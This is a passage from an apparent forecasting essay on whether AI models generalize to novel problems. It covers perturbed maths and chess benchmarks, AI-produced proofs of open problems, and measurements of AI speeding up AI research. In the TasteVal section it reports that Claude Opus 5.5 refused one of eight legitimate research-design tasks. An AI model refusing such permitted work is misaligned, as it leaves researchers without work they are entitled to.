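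Another of the team's experiments gives better evidence that familiar patterns can mislead models. Showing a model the original problem and its solution before the hard version sometimes made its answer worse. The hard version was the same either way, so its difficulty can't explain the change. GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake when it treated an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game as Breakout.

Huang and colleagues banned tools because a short program that tries every possibility would have solved many of the problems. For the round-table problem, such a program would only need to check 720 ordered choices of three people. An agent that can run code might therefore have a much smaller gap than the same model without tools.

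A more recent test suggests that models can drop a familiar pattern when instructed to. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests how well models in the role of a robot handle everyday social situations. One edition gives the model explicit household norms, and the researchers also ran it with those norms reversed. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model passed with the original norms, it also passed with the reversed ones. But following stated norms is easier than noticing unaided that a technique no longer applies, so this doesn't show that the problem in *MATH-Perturb* has gone away.

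### Chess away from the openings

Chess has an important advantage over altered mathematics problems because the rules for a legal move are the same in every position. Pleiss and colleagues therefore consider the rise in illegal moves on unfamiliar boards their strongest evidence that models fail to generalize. An unusual position may make a good move harder to find, but a player who knows the rules should still find a legal one, if more slowly. The paper cites an experiment in which novices and experts looked for double checks in an unfamiliar notation. They were slower than with the usual symbols, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

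Most of the remaining failures with reasoning involve the rule that a player in check must get out of it. At moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions where it was in check and in only 0.9% of the others. It made no illegal moves on near-familiar boards, though it was in check on only 17 of those. So at this level of effort GPT-5 could apply the other rules to unfamiliar boards, but it sometimes failed to notice or answer a check.

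The quality of its moves improved less evenly. With little or no reasoning, none of the GPT models chose better moves on unfamiliar boards than a program picking legal moves at random, even when the researchers counted only legal moves. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss per move fell by 70% on familiar boards but by only 6% on unfamiliar ones. Raising GPT-5 to moderate reasoning effort then cut its loss on unfamiliar boards by 65%, a much larger improvement than a forecaster would have predicted by extending the earlier trend.

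Pleiss and colleagues still conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, partly because it helped less per token on unfamiliar boards. Each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by 22.5% on familiar boards and 3.8% on unfamiliar ones. This comparison exaggerates the difference because GPT-5 spent about five times as many tokens on the unfamiliar boards. In total, reasoning reduced the loss by 77% on familiar boards and 65% on unfamiliar ones.

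### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test in which small variations still cause the best models to make mistakes. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

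The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On a strict score, which requires a model to get all four variants right across repeated attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%. One model's strict score was 80.1 points below its score with retries allowed.

The fall from about 97% to 85.8% could come from simple unreliability rather than from the variants being unfamiliar. A model that can do every question but slips at random on 3% of its answers would have a 0.97⁴, or about 89%, chance of getting all four variants in a family right if it answered each once. A model that never slips but cannot do 3% of the questions, with no two of these in the same family, would fail in 12% of the families and so score 88%.

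Repeating the questions would distinguish the careless model from the patchy one. With four attempts at every variant, the careless model needs 16 correct answers in a row and succeeds in about 61% of families, while the patchy model still scores 88%. If the strict score also requires 16 correct answers, the real models' average of 85.8% implies that their errors cluster on certain questions. The best five models can sometimes answer even these questions, since all five scored 100% when retries were allowed. Publishing separate scores for repeats of the same question and for different variants would show how much of the inconsistency comes from each. This matters for risk because an attacker can overcome random slips by retrying, but not a model's complete inability to do a task.

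Even errors that cluster on certain questions need not come from unfamiliarity. Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions specially for the exam, so the variants are no newer to a model than the originals. The main difficulty seems to be visual perception, which accounts for 73% of wrong answers, including miscounted objects and mistakes about position or direction. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. If a model miscounts mugs in one picture but not in another, the first picture may be harder to make out.

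The team also chose questions in a way that makes models look worse than they would on everyday ones. It kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This selection makes sense for a test of weak points, but the resulting failure rate doesn't apply to easy questions in general.

### When a drop is evidence of memorization

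The clearest evidence of memorization in *MATH-Perturb* comes from a comparison that the difficulty objection does not affect. Developers may freely train models on the MATH collection's training set but are supposed to keep its test set out of training. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialized in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 5.2% of the original test problems. On the simple versions, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%, respectively. Its advantage on the training problems disappeared when the details changed, as one would expect if it had memorized those problems.

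The stronger models show no such pattern. On the original problems, o1-mini scored 93.9% on the training set and 94.8% on the test set. On the hard versions, GPT-4o lost more points on problems from the training set, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini lost more on those from the test set. Memorizing individual problems therefore probably explains little of the drop. However, the comparison is less reliable for these models because the test problems have also been online for years, and the models' developers may have accidentally trained on them.

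People do worse on unfamiliar problems too. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) asked adults a well-known trick question and whether they had seen it before. Of those who hadn't, 33.3% gave the tempting wrong answer, compared with 13.7% of those who had. Some of this difference may arise because people who enjoy puzzles have seen more of them and are better at them. But people can evidently reason despite this gap of about 20 points, so a similar gap in a model doesn't prove that it can't.

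Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by training models on chosen facts themselves. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models on biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly did not know. A model might learn that a certain gene is active in embryos and, separately, that a certain drug targets that gene. The models recalled single facts at least 97% of the time. They correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required joining two facts, such as which drug targets the gene that is active in embryos.

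Other questions asked what two items had in common, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. On these, the models scored 77% to 98%. But they had memorized the same answer for each drug separately, so they could often succeed by repeating it. A small drop on altered problems does not prove understanding, because some alterations leave the memorized answer correct. That is why Huang and colleagues made sure every altered problem had a new answer.

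Dai and colleagues also found that the models often contained the information needed to answer questions they got wrong. A language model processes text in a series of layers. The team copied a model's internal representation of an item, such as a gene, from one layer to another, then let the model continue. This raised accuracy on the questions that join two facts to between 18% and 54%. These figures are an upper limit because the team used the most effective layers it found. Changing the training so that the information reached the right layers nearly doubled a Qwen model's accuracy on these questions, with no loss of recall. These models are tiny compared with the leading ones, but the result shows that the gap between recalling and using knowledge can shrink without the model learning new facts.

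## Open problems in mathematics

Changing the details of a school problem makes a memorized answer useless. An open problem has no known answer to memorize, but its solution may still recombine published methods, and a model trained on the literature of many fields is well placed to find such a combination. So when an AI system solves an open problem, a forecaster also has to check whether the proof used a new method.

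The rarest kind of new method is a new theory, a set of concepts that others can use on other problems. Évariste Galois, for example, invented much of what became group theory to work out which polynomial equations can be solved by a formula. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even the most impressive AI contributions up to mid-2026 applied known techniques. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biggest results came after that.

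### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers with an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

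"Solutions or progress" includes partial results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They also found that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The numbers in this table are calculated from those percentages.

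| | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete machine-checkable proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by trying many candidates. Most of the rest are general proofs, so that kind of trial and error can't explain the whole release.

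A Lean proof settles whether an answer is right but doesn't show where the method came from. The model's reasoning would help show that, but OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results.

### What the 9% depends on

A success rate on open problems means little unless we know how the problems were chosen. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, points out in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that experts and students may avoid problems with a reputation for difficulty. Some easy problems could therefore stay open for decades, and he expects language models to keep finding them.

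Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 problems were easy but neglected, and that the model solved 360 of those and 12 of the other 3,600. Its 372 successes would equal the total for a model that solves about 9% of problems of every kind. But its chance of solving a problem that experts had seriously attacked would be about 0.3%, compared with about 9% for the other model.

Neglected problems probably don't account for the whole release. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI models rank as the top open problems in mathematics. The success rate on these problems was therefore at least 18%, twice the overall rate, and would be higher if OpenAI didn't pose all 500. This may be because famous problems have large literatures, which give a model more methods to combine. However, prominent problems are not necessarily hard.

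Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. A model with an independent 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt would solve 9.6% of them if it had five attempts at each. OpenAI's submissions to First Proof, an earlier test with research-level problems, included some solutions that people had chosen as the best of a few attempts. Retrying is legitimate, especially when a proof checker can reject failures automatically, but when people choose the best attempt, the result partly reflects their skill.

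The third difficulty is unreported failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented solutions to ten problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it tried. In *OpenAI, updated* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, passed on a rumour that the number was about 500, which would make the success rate 2%. He didn't know how well informed his source was, and a reader replied that OpenAI was also said to have plenty of unpublished results.

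Counting the failures also raises the cost per solution. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the August solutions cost roughly $2,000. That is $200 per solution if it covers all ten, though Willison took it to mean up to $2,000 each. Either way, if the rumour is right and failures cost as much as successes, the real cost per solution was 50 times higher. The three-hour average in October likewise covers only successes. If the failures took as long, the model needed about 32 hours for each problem on which it made progress, and 51 for each full solution.

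These rates don't establish a trend, because a rise from 2% to 9% could come from a better model or from easier problems. Leech and colleagues also mention that OpenAI had announced a rate of 45% before October, and the fivefold drop since then is not evidence that its models got worse.

A fixed set of problems is a better basis for comparison. Epoch AI maintains one, called FrontierMath: Open Problems, partly so that AI results can be reported as a share of a known total. In September, Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for problems that people solved by directing a model whose contribution was probably essential. It had previously counted all such solutions as human.

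### Old methods and a strange new code

The October release includes one result whose importance far exceeds the novelty of its methods. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, an infinite sum that mathematicians extend to the complex numbers. The function's zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how regularly prime numbers occur. Apart from some well-understood zeros, all of them have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that the real part of these other zeros is always exactly 1/2.

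Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing region at the edge of this strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. As a result, the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most about *x*^(7/8), whereas the full hypothesis would give a bound of about *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10¹⁶, these bounds are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, ignoring smaller factors.

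Leech and colleagues quote Persiflage's opinion that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis. Yet they suggest the paper may not be very original. It proves a new sieve, a tool for filtering numbers by their divisors, but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, so the result probably took far more than three hours of computing.

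The proof of the unique games conjecture is harder to classify. The conjecture implies that, for a range of optimization problems, no efficient program can approximate the answer even slightly better than a standard method does. Proofs in this area rely on codes, which spread information out so that a few random checks reveal an error.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years. She found "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively and unlike either of the two codes she would have expected. She thought a proof with a more natural code might still exist, and she complained that the paper was unreadable without AI help. These were text messages from the evening of the release, when hardly anyone had understood the proof. But if she is right about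 the code, the model invented a central part of the proof, which is more than recombination, even if it falls short of a new theory.

Arguments that look new can also come from earlier work. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, reports that two mathematicians recognized their own uncited arguments in the August proofs. Moshkovitz found many of the citations in the unique games paper irrelevant. With citations missing or irrelevant, even specialists will need time to work out which ideas came from the literature.

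### The invariant subspace problem

In December 2026, Anthropic published a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite lists of complex numbers. The lists for which the squared sizes of the numbers have a finite sum form a *Hilbert space*. An *operator* is a rule that turns each of these lists into another, respects addition and scaling, and doesn't stretch any list by more than some fixed factor.

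The shift is a simple operator that moves every number in a list one place along and puts a 0 at the front. A list that starts with 0 still does after the shift, so the lists that start with 0 form an *invariant subspace*, a part of the space that the operator always maps into itself. The problem is whether every operator has a closed invariant subspace (one that includes its own limits) other than the whole space and the one containing only the list of all zeros.

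If an operator is a counterexample, you can start with any list that isn't all zeros, apply the operator repeatedly, and add up multiples of the results to get as close as you like to any list in the space. The shift fails because a list that starts with 0 only produces lists that also start with 0.

Per Enflo and Charles Read had constructed operators like this decades earlier, but in other Banach spaces, a broader class where lengths obey weaker rules and angles need not exist. The Hilbert-space version stayed open, and neglect is not a plausible reason, since many specialists had tried to solve it and Enflo himself posted a preprint in 2023 arguing for the opposite answer.

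An internal Claude model found the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. The paper is five pages long, according to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026). Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) includes an explanation for children that describes the operator as a stack of tiny shifting blocks. Shifts are among the most familiar objects in the subject, and there were already counterexamples in similar spaces. What seems new is arranging the blocks so that no nontrivial closed invariant subspace remains. That looks like very ingenious recombination, but a children's explanation is too simple to show how much of the arrangement has precedents.

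People did little of the mathematics. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself then rebuilt the Lean proof separately and ran it through three checking programs, which all accepted it. It also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces, for which the answer was already known.

### The Riemann hypothesis

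Levent Alpöge, a mathematician working with Claude, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. A person contributed much more to this proof than to the invariant subspace counterexample, and the work started from an old analogy.

By the 1940s, mathematicians had proved a version of the hypothesis for equations in finite number systems, such as arithmetic on a clock with a prime number of hours. This version limits how many solutions an equation can have. Sergei Stepanov later found a simpler way to prove the limit. He constructed a polynomial that vanishes several times at every solution, as *x*³ does three times at 0. A polynomial of degree *d* can vanish at most *d* times, counting repeats, so if it vanishes *m* times at each of *N* solutions, *N* is at most *d*/*m*. For example, if a polynomial of degree 1,000 vanishes ten times at each solution, there can be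 at most 100 solutions.

A serious obstacle to using Stepanov's method on the primes was that detecting the repeats takes derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says that he and Claude combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and that he then steered the work to a real setting where the same thing might happen. A chain of *theta lifts* replaced repeated vanishing. A theta lift is a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain does the job of one more repeat. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him from there.

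*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into three steps. First, the chains of lifts, together with other advanced tools from number theory, show that certain sums over primes stay below a limit on long stretches of numbers. Second, analysis shows that a zero to the right of 1/2 would make the sums exceed that limit. Third, the symmetry of the zeta function excludes zeros to the left. The last two steps are well understood, so the difficulty is in the first.

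Theta lifts and the analogy with finite number systems were both old, but using one to supply what the other lacked was new. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compared five Lean proofs, two found with AI and three by people. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, also the highest share.

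This fits the idea that AI's advantage is breadth, but the evidence is rough. Zador stresses that he isn't a mathematician and that software did the sorting, largely from file names. The comparison includes only one other AI proof, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Riemann proof is also very long, which gave it more room to involve many fields.

Zador also recounts two predictions by the mathematician Terence Tao. In March 2026, Tao said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, he said that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Tao's March prediction may well have been right, because the proof seems to depend on a new connection,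 but he was wrong about whether AI could help find one.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) compares the proof to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake. The comparison is apt here because Move 37 astonished people but was still a legal move in an old game.

Alpöge's share of the credit is hard to determine. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Persiflage writes that Alpöge has been better than perhaps anyone else at getting AI to produce new theorems, but can't tell how much of that success comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what an agent can discover without guidance than the invariant subspace counterexample is.

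### Elliptic curves of high rank

Another case from the same autumn looks more like a limit. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and number theorists look for its solutions in fractions. One solution here is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point leads to another, *x* = 129/100, *y* = −383/1000, and similar steps produce infinitely many more. The *rank* is the number of independent solutions needed to generate infinite families like this, and for this curve it is 1. Curves of high rank are very hard to find.

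Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine reported this in November under the headline "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. AI helped people get more out of this familiar method, but nobody has settled whether ranks have an upper limit, which may require a new idea.

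That is a fair description of this case, but it doesn't establish a general limit. Mathematicians haven't settled the deeper question either. Elkies reached 28 in 2006, and the record rose by one over the next 18 years, then by three in a few months. Progress that much faster can matter a great deal, even if it comes from a known method.

### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

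Proving a theorem used to be a good proxy for understanding its proof, because people who proved theorems nearly always understood their proofs. That is no longer true. Alpöge published the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files before he fully understood it himself. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that two independent programs accepted the full proof within a day. Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page second version reduced the central inequality to 13 simpler statements but had not yet proved any of them in human-readable form.

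Persiflage agrees with the medallists about the goal and tells students that mathematics isn't a race. But he doesn't think Alpöge should have held the proof back. He borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that already holds every possible proof. Alpöge took one book off the shelf, and now everybody can try to read it. In this view, an AI proof gives mathematicians more to understand. Aaronson similarly expects that people who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers could do all sorts of new things with them.

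Whether that happens depends on someone reading the results. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on the major ones and has changed how it publishes them. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company gave its next three results to expert "shepherds" to complete. One of those results disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time a computer needs to solve certain puzzles.

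The lack of understanding matters less for forecasting risk than for mathematics. A correct proof that nobody can follow is still a discovery, and an attack can work without anyone knowing why. The medallists' point still matters to forecasters, because mathematicians also decide what to ask and which concepts to define, and the success rate on the 4,000 problems doesn't measure how well a model would do that. Each problem came with a precise question that people had already judged worth asking, and a computer can check a formal proof.

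## AI research: carrying out a specified task and choosing what to try

People had already asked the mathematical questions that the models answered, but researchers who build AI systems rarely start from a question that precise. They decide which problem is worth working on and which experiment to run next, then write the code, run it and interpret the result. Much of this is specified work, which suits agents well, but deciding what to try is closer to exploration.

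AI research matters most to forecasts of rapid progress because an agent that improves at it helps to build successors that may be better at everything, including novel tasks. A forecaster who extends past trends in the familiar–novel gap assumes that the pace of research will stay the same.

### How much help it takes to double the pace

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why agents would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of AI progress. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each contributes half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2.

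Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where these matter equally, progress varies with the square root of each. Tripling progress without more computing power therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. In informal surveys, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about twelve times.

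Running more copies of an agent can add labour but not computing power for experiments. Someone who chooses experiments well gets more out of the same chips. If agents can only carry out instructions, people still have to choose the experiments, and scarce computing power limits how much the agents can help.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up a leading company's research comes from a study by METR, the non-profit that also measures time horizons. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study in detail. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified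 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

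METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check that guess because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to the assessment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

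The result covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show how quickly the models are improving at everything else. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to more complex work. Developers can train models directly on tasks that software can grade, so progress on those tasks could easily be faster than progress in choosing a research problem.

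But the restriction applies only to how METR measured the models. The research that produced them at Anthropic includes many vague problems and unexpected results, and it still produced better models about twice as fast. METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described early signs of this. If METR is right about the cause, agents can greatly accelerate research while people still supply most of the important ideas. A wide gap between how well agents carry out tasks and how well they choose what to try is therefore poor evidence that progress will stay slow.

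### Google DeepMind's faster releases

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and said it had helped speed up its launch schedule. The article uses the term broadly, for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors, so ordinary help with programming would count.

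Faster releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, a laboratory needs increasing help just to maintain its pace, so AI could be a major cause of progress even if progress doesn't accelerate. An interview is also weaker evidence than METR's measurements, and Kavukcuoglu, as reported, didn't distinguish help with execution from help with choosing what to try.

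Counting how often people still step in wouldn't show how much AI helps, because the count could be high even if programming had become much faster. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours on a code change and now spends ten minutes directing an agent that writes it. A company that counted the changes people steer would include this one, although the engineer's time has fallen by 96%.

### TasteVal's measure of experimental judgement

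Researchers often call the ability to choose good problems and experiments *research taste*. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this ability in *TasteVal* by separating experiment design from programming. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but could not write or run experiment code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code and reported back without giving research advice.

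The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they did not use. The researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages and must select 500 million for training a small language model. The model's score depends equally on all nine languages. Dividing the selection equally would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, but the Zulu text has only about 12 million, so the model would train on it between four and five times. The researcher has to decide whether that much repetition helps, which pages to throw out, and which of these ideas are worth testing.

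Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for training AI. The team recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. The experts directed the same programming agent but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The main measure is:

compute multiplier = hours of computing the expert needed / hours of computing the model needed

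The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, which is the worse of their two final scores. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a final score that the model matched in 20, the multiplier is 2. The team averaged these ratios over six runs per task and then over tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so its result comes from the other seven. The average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

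Frontier models' compute multipliers doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every 3 months since. In final score, Opus 5.5's improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was only 1.14 times the expert's, and this measure has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The two results are compatible because many extra hours late in a run may improve the score only slightly, so a small lead in score can correspond to a large lead in hours. But they support different forecasts. The compute multiplier indicates how much sooner a laboratory could get results that experts would have reached anyway, while the final score is better evidence of whether models get further than experts do.

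The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

### Open-ended, but not very novel

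The TasteVal tasks are new to the models in one sense, because the team wrote them from scratch and checked that no solutions were online. They are also open-ended, with many possible approaches and a best achievable score far beyond what experts reached. But the solutions didn't need new ideas. The team had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

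- *Tuned* submissions follow an existing recipe, perhaps with better settings.
- *Composed* submissions combine published components in a new way.
- *Modified* submissions change the structure of at least one component.
- *Invented* submissions have at least one structural component with no precedent in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful runs. Most runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5 had composed submissions. These recombine existing ideas, as much of the AI mathematics does, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ones.

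The experts didn't invent either, so these results don't show that the models can't. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Either the tasks don't reward invention, or 40 hours on one chip is too little for it.

Another experiment specified four of the tasks less clearly. The model was no longer told how its work would be scored and had to build its own measure of progress, as researchers often do. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The newer model lost more in absolute terms, but both multipliers fell by more than half, so the relative gap between clear and vague tasks was not obviously larger in the newer model.

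A forecaster can convert this loss into a time lag. If multipliers on vague tasks also double every three months, halving the multiplier sets a model back by about three months. Opus 5.0 might have kept between 19% and 104% of its efficiency, so the lag could be anywhere from zero to about seven months. Even seven months is short compared with most forecasts of when AI will transform research. However, the vague tasks still specified the problem to solve.

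Progress may be slower in predicting how an experiment will turn out, which helps a researcher decide whether to run it. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between a naive guess, which repeats the previous experiment's score, and the estimated limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

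### Knowing what you don't know

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the video game Minecraft to try to locate the point at which discovery fails. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?*, they asked agents to build circuits that light lamps in a given pattern. The circuits use redstone dust, which carries a signal that fades after 15 blocks. A repeater restores the signal but delays it and lets it through in only one direction. Four lamps may need only basic wiring, but 64 lamps require an agent to understand fading and repeaters. The basics are widely known, but language models often lack the precise details and have to find them by experiment.

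The team tested eight models in Claude Code on 25 tasks, with eight runs of each. It then added hints that named the subject to investigate, such as the direction of signal flow, without giving the answer. Next, it added a "scientist" agent that ran controlled experiments and recorded each finding with its evidence and limits. The team attributed the gain from hints to a gap in identifying what is unknown, the further gain from the scientist to a gap in discovering it, and all remaining failures to a gap in applying knowledge.

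| Model | Success without help | Identification gap | Discovery gap | Application gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0% | 26.5 points | 11.5 points | 36.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 25.5 points | 9.0 points | 40.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 25.0 points | 13.0 points | 41.0 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.0% | 22.5 points | 7.5 points | 47.0 points |
| Grok 4 | 22.5% | 20.0 points | 14.0 points | 43.5 points |
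| Qwen3-235B | 18.5% | 24.0 points | 13.0 points | 44.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.0% | 15.0 points | 14.0 points | 57.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 27.0 points | 9.0 points | 53.5 points |

Hints roughly doubled most models' success rates. An agent that knew what to ask could often find the answer and use it, even without the scientist. Application was still the largest gap for every model. No model solved any task at the hardest of the five levels, even with both kinds of help, and those tasks account for 20 points of each application gap.

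Zhou, Tang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck for leading models is shifting from solving problems to asking the right questions. The evidence for this shift is modest. The application gap is clearly smaller in the stronger models, but the identification gap is about the same size in Gemini 3 Pro as in Qwen3-32B, the weakest model. Hints eliminated a larger share of failures for the top three models in the table (32% to 36%) than for the others (17% to 30%). With 200 attempts per score, differences of a few points between models could easily be due to chance.

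The labels also don't separate the gaps as fully as they appear to, as the team acknowledges. A hint tells an agent what to investigate, but it also reveals that there is something to investigate, which alone might prompt the agent to experiment. The scientist might have helped more if it had come before the hints. The models are also old by now. On TasteVal, Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.12, about a nineteenth of Opus 5.5's. The division into three gaps is more useful to a forecaster today than the percentages.

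### Choosing the problem

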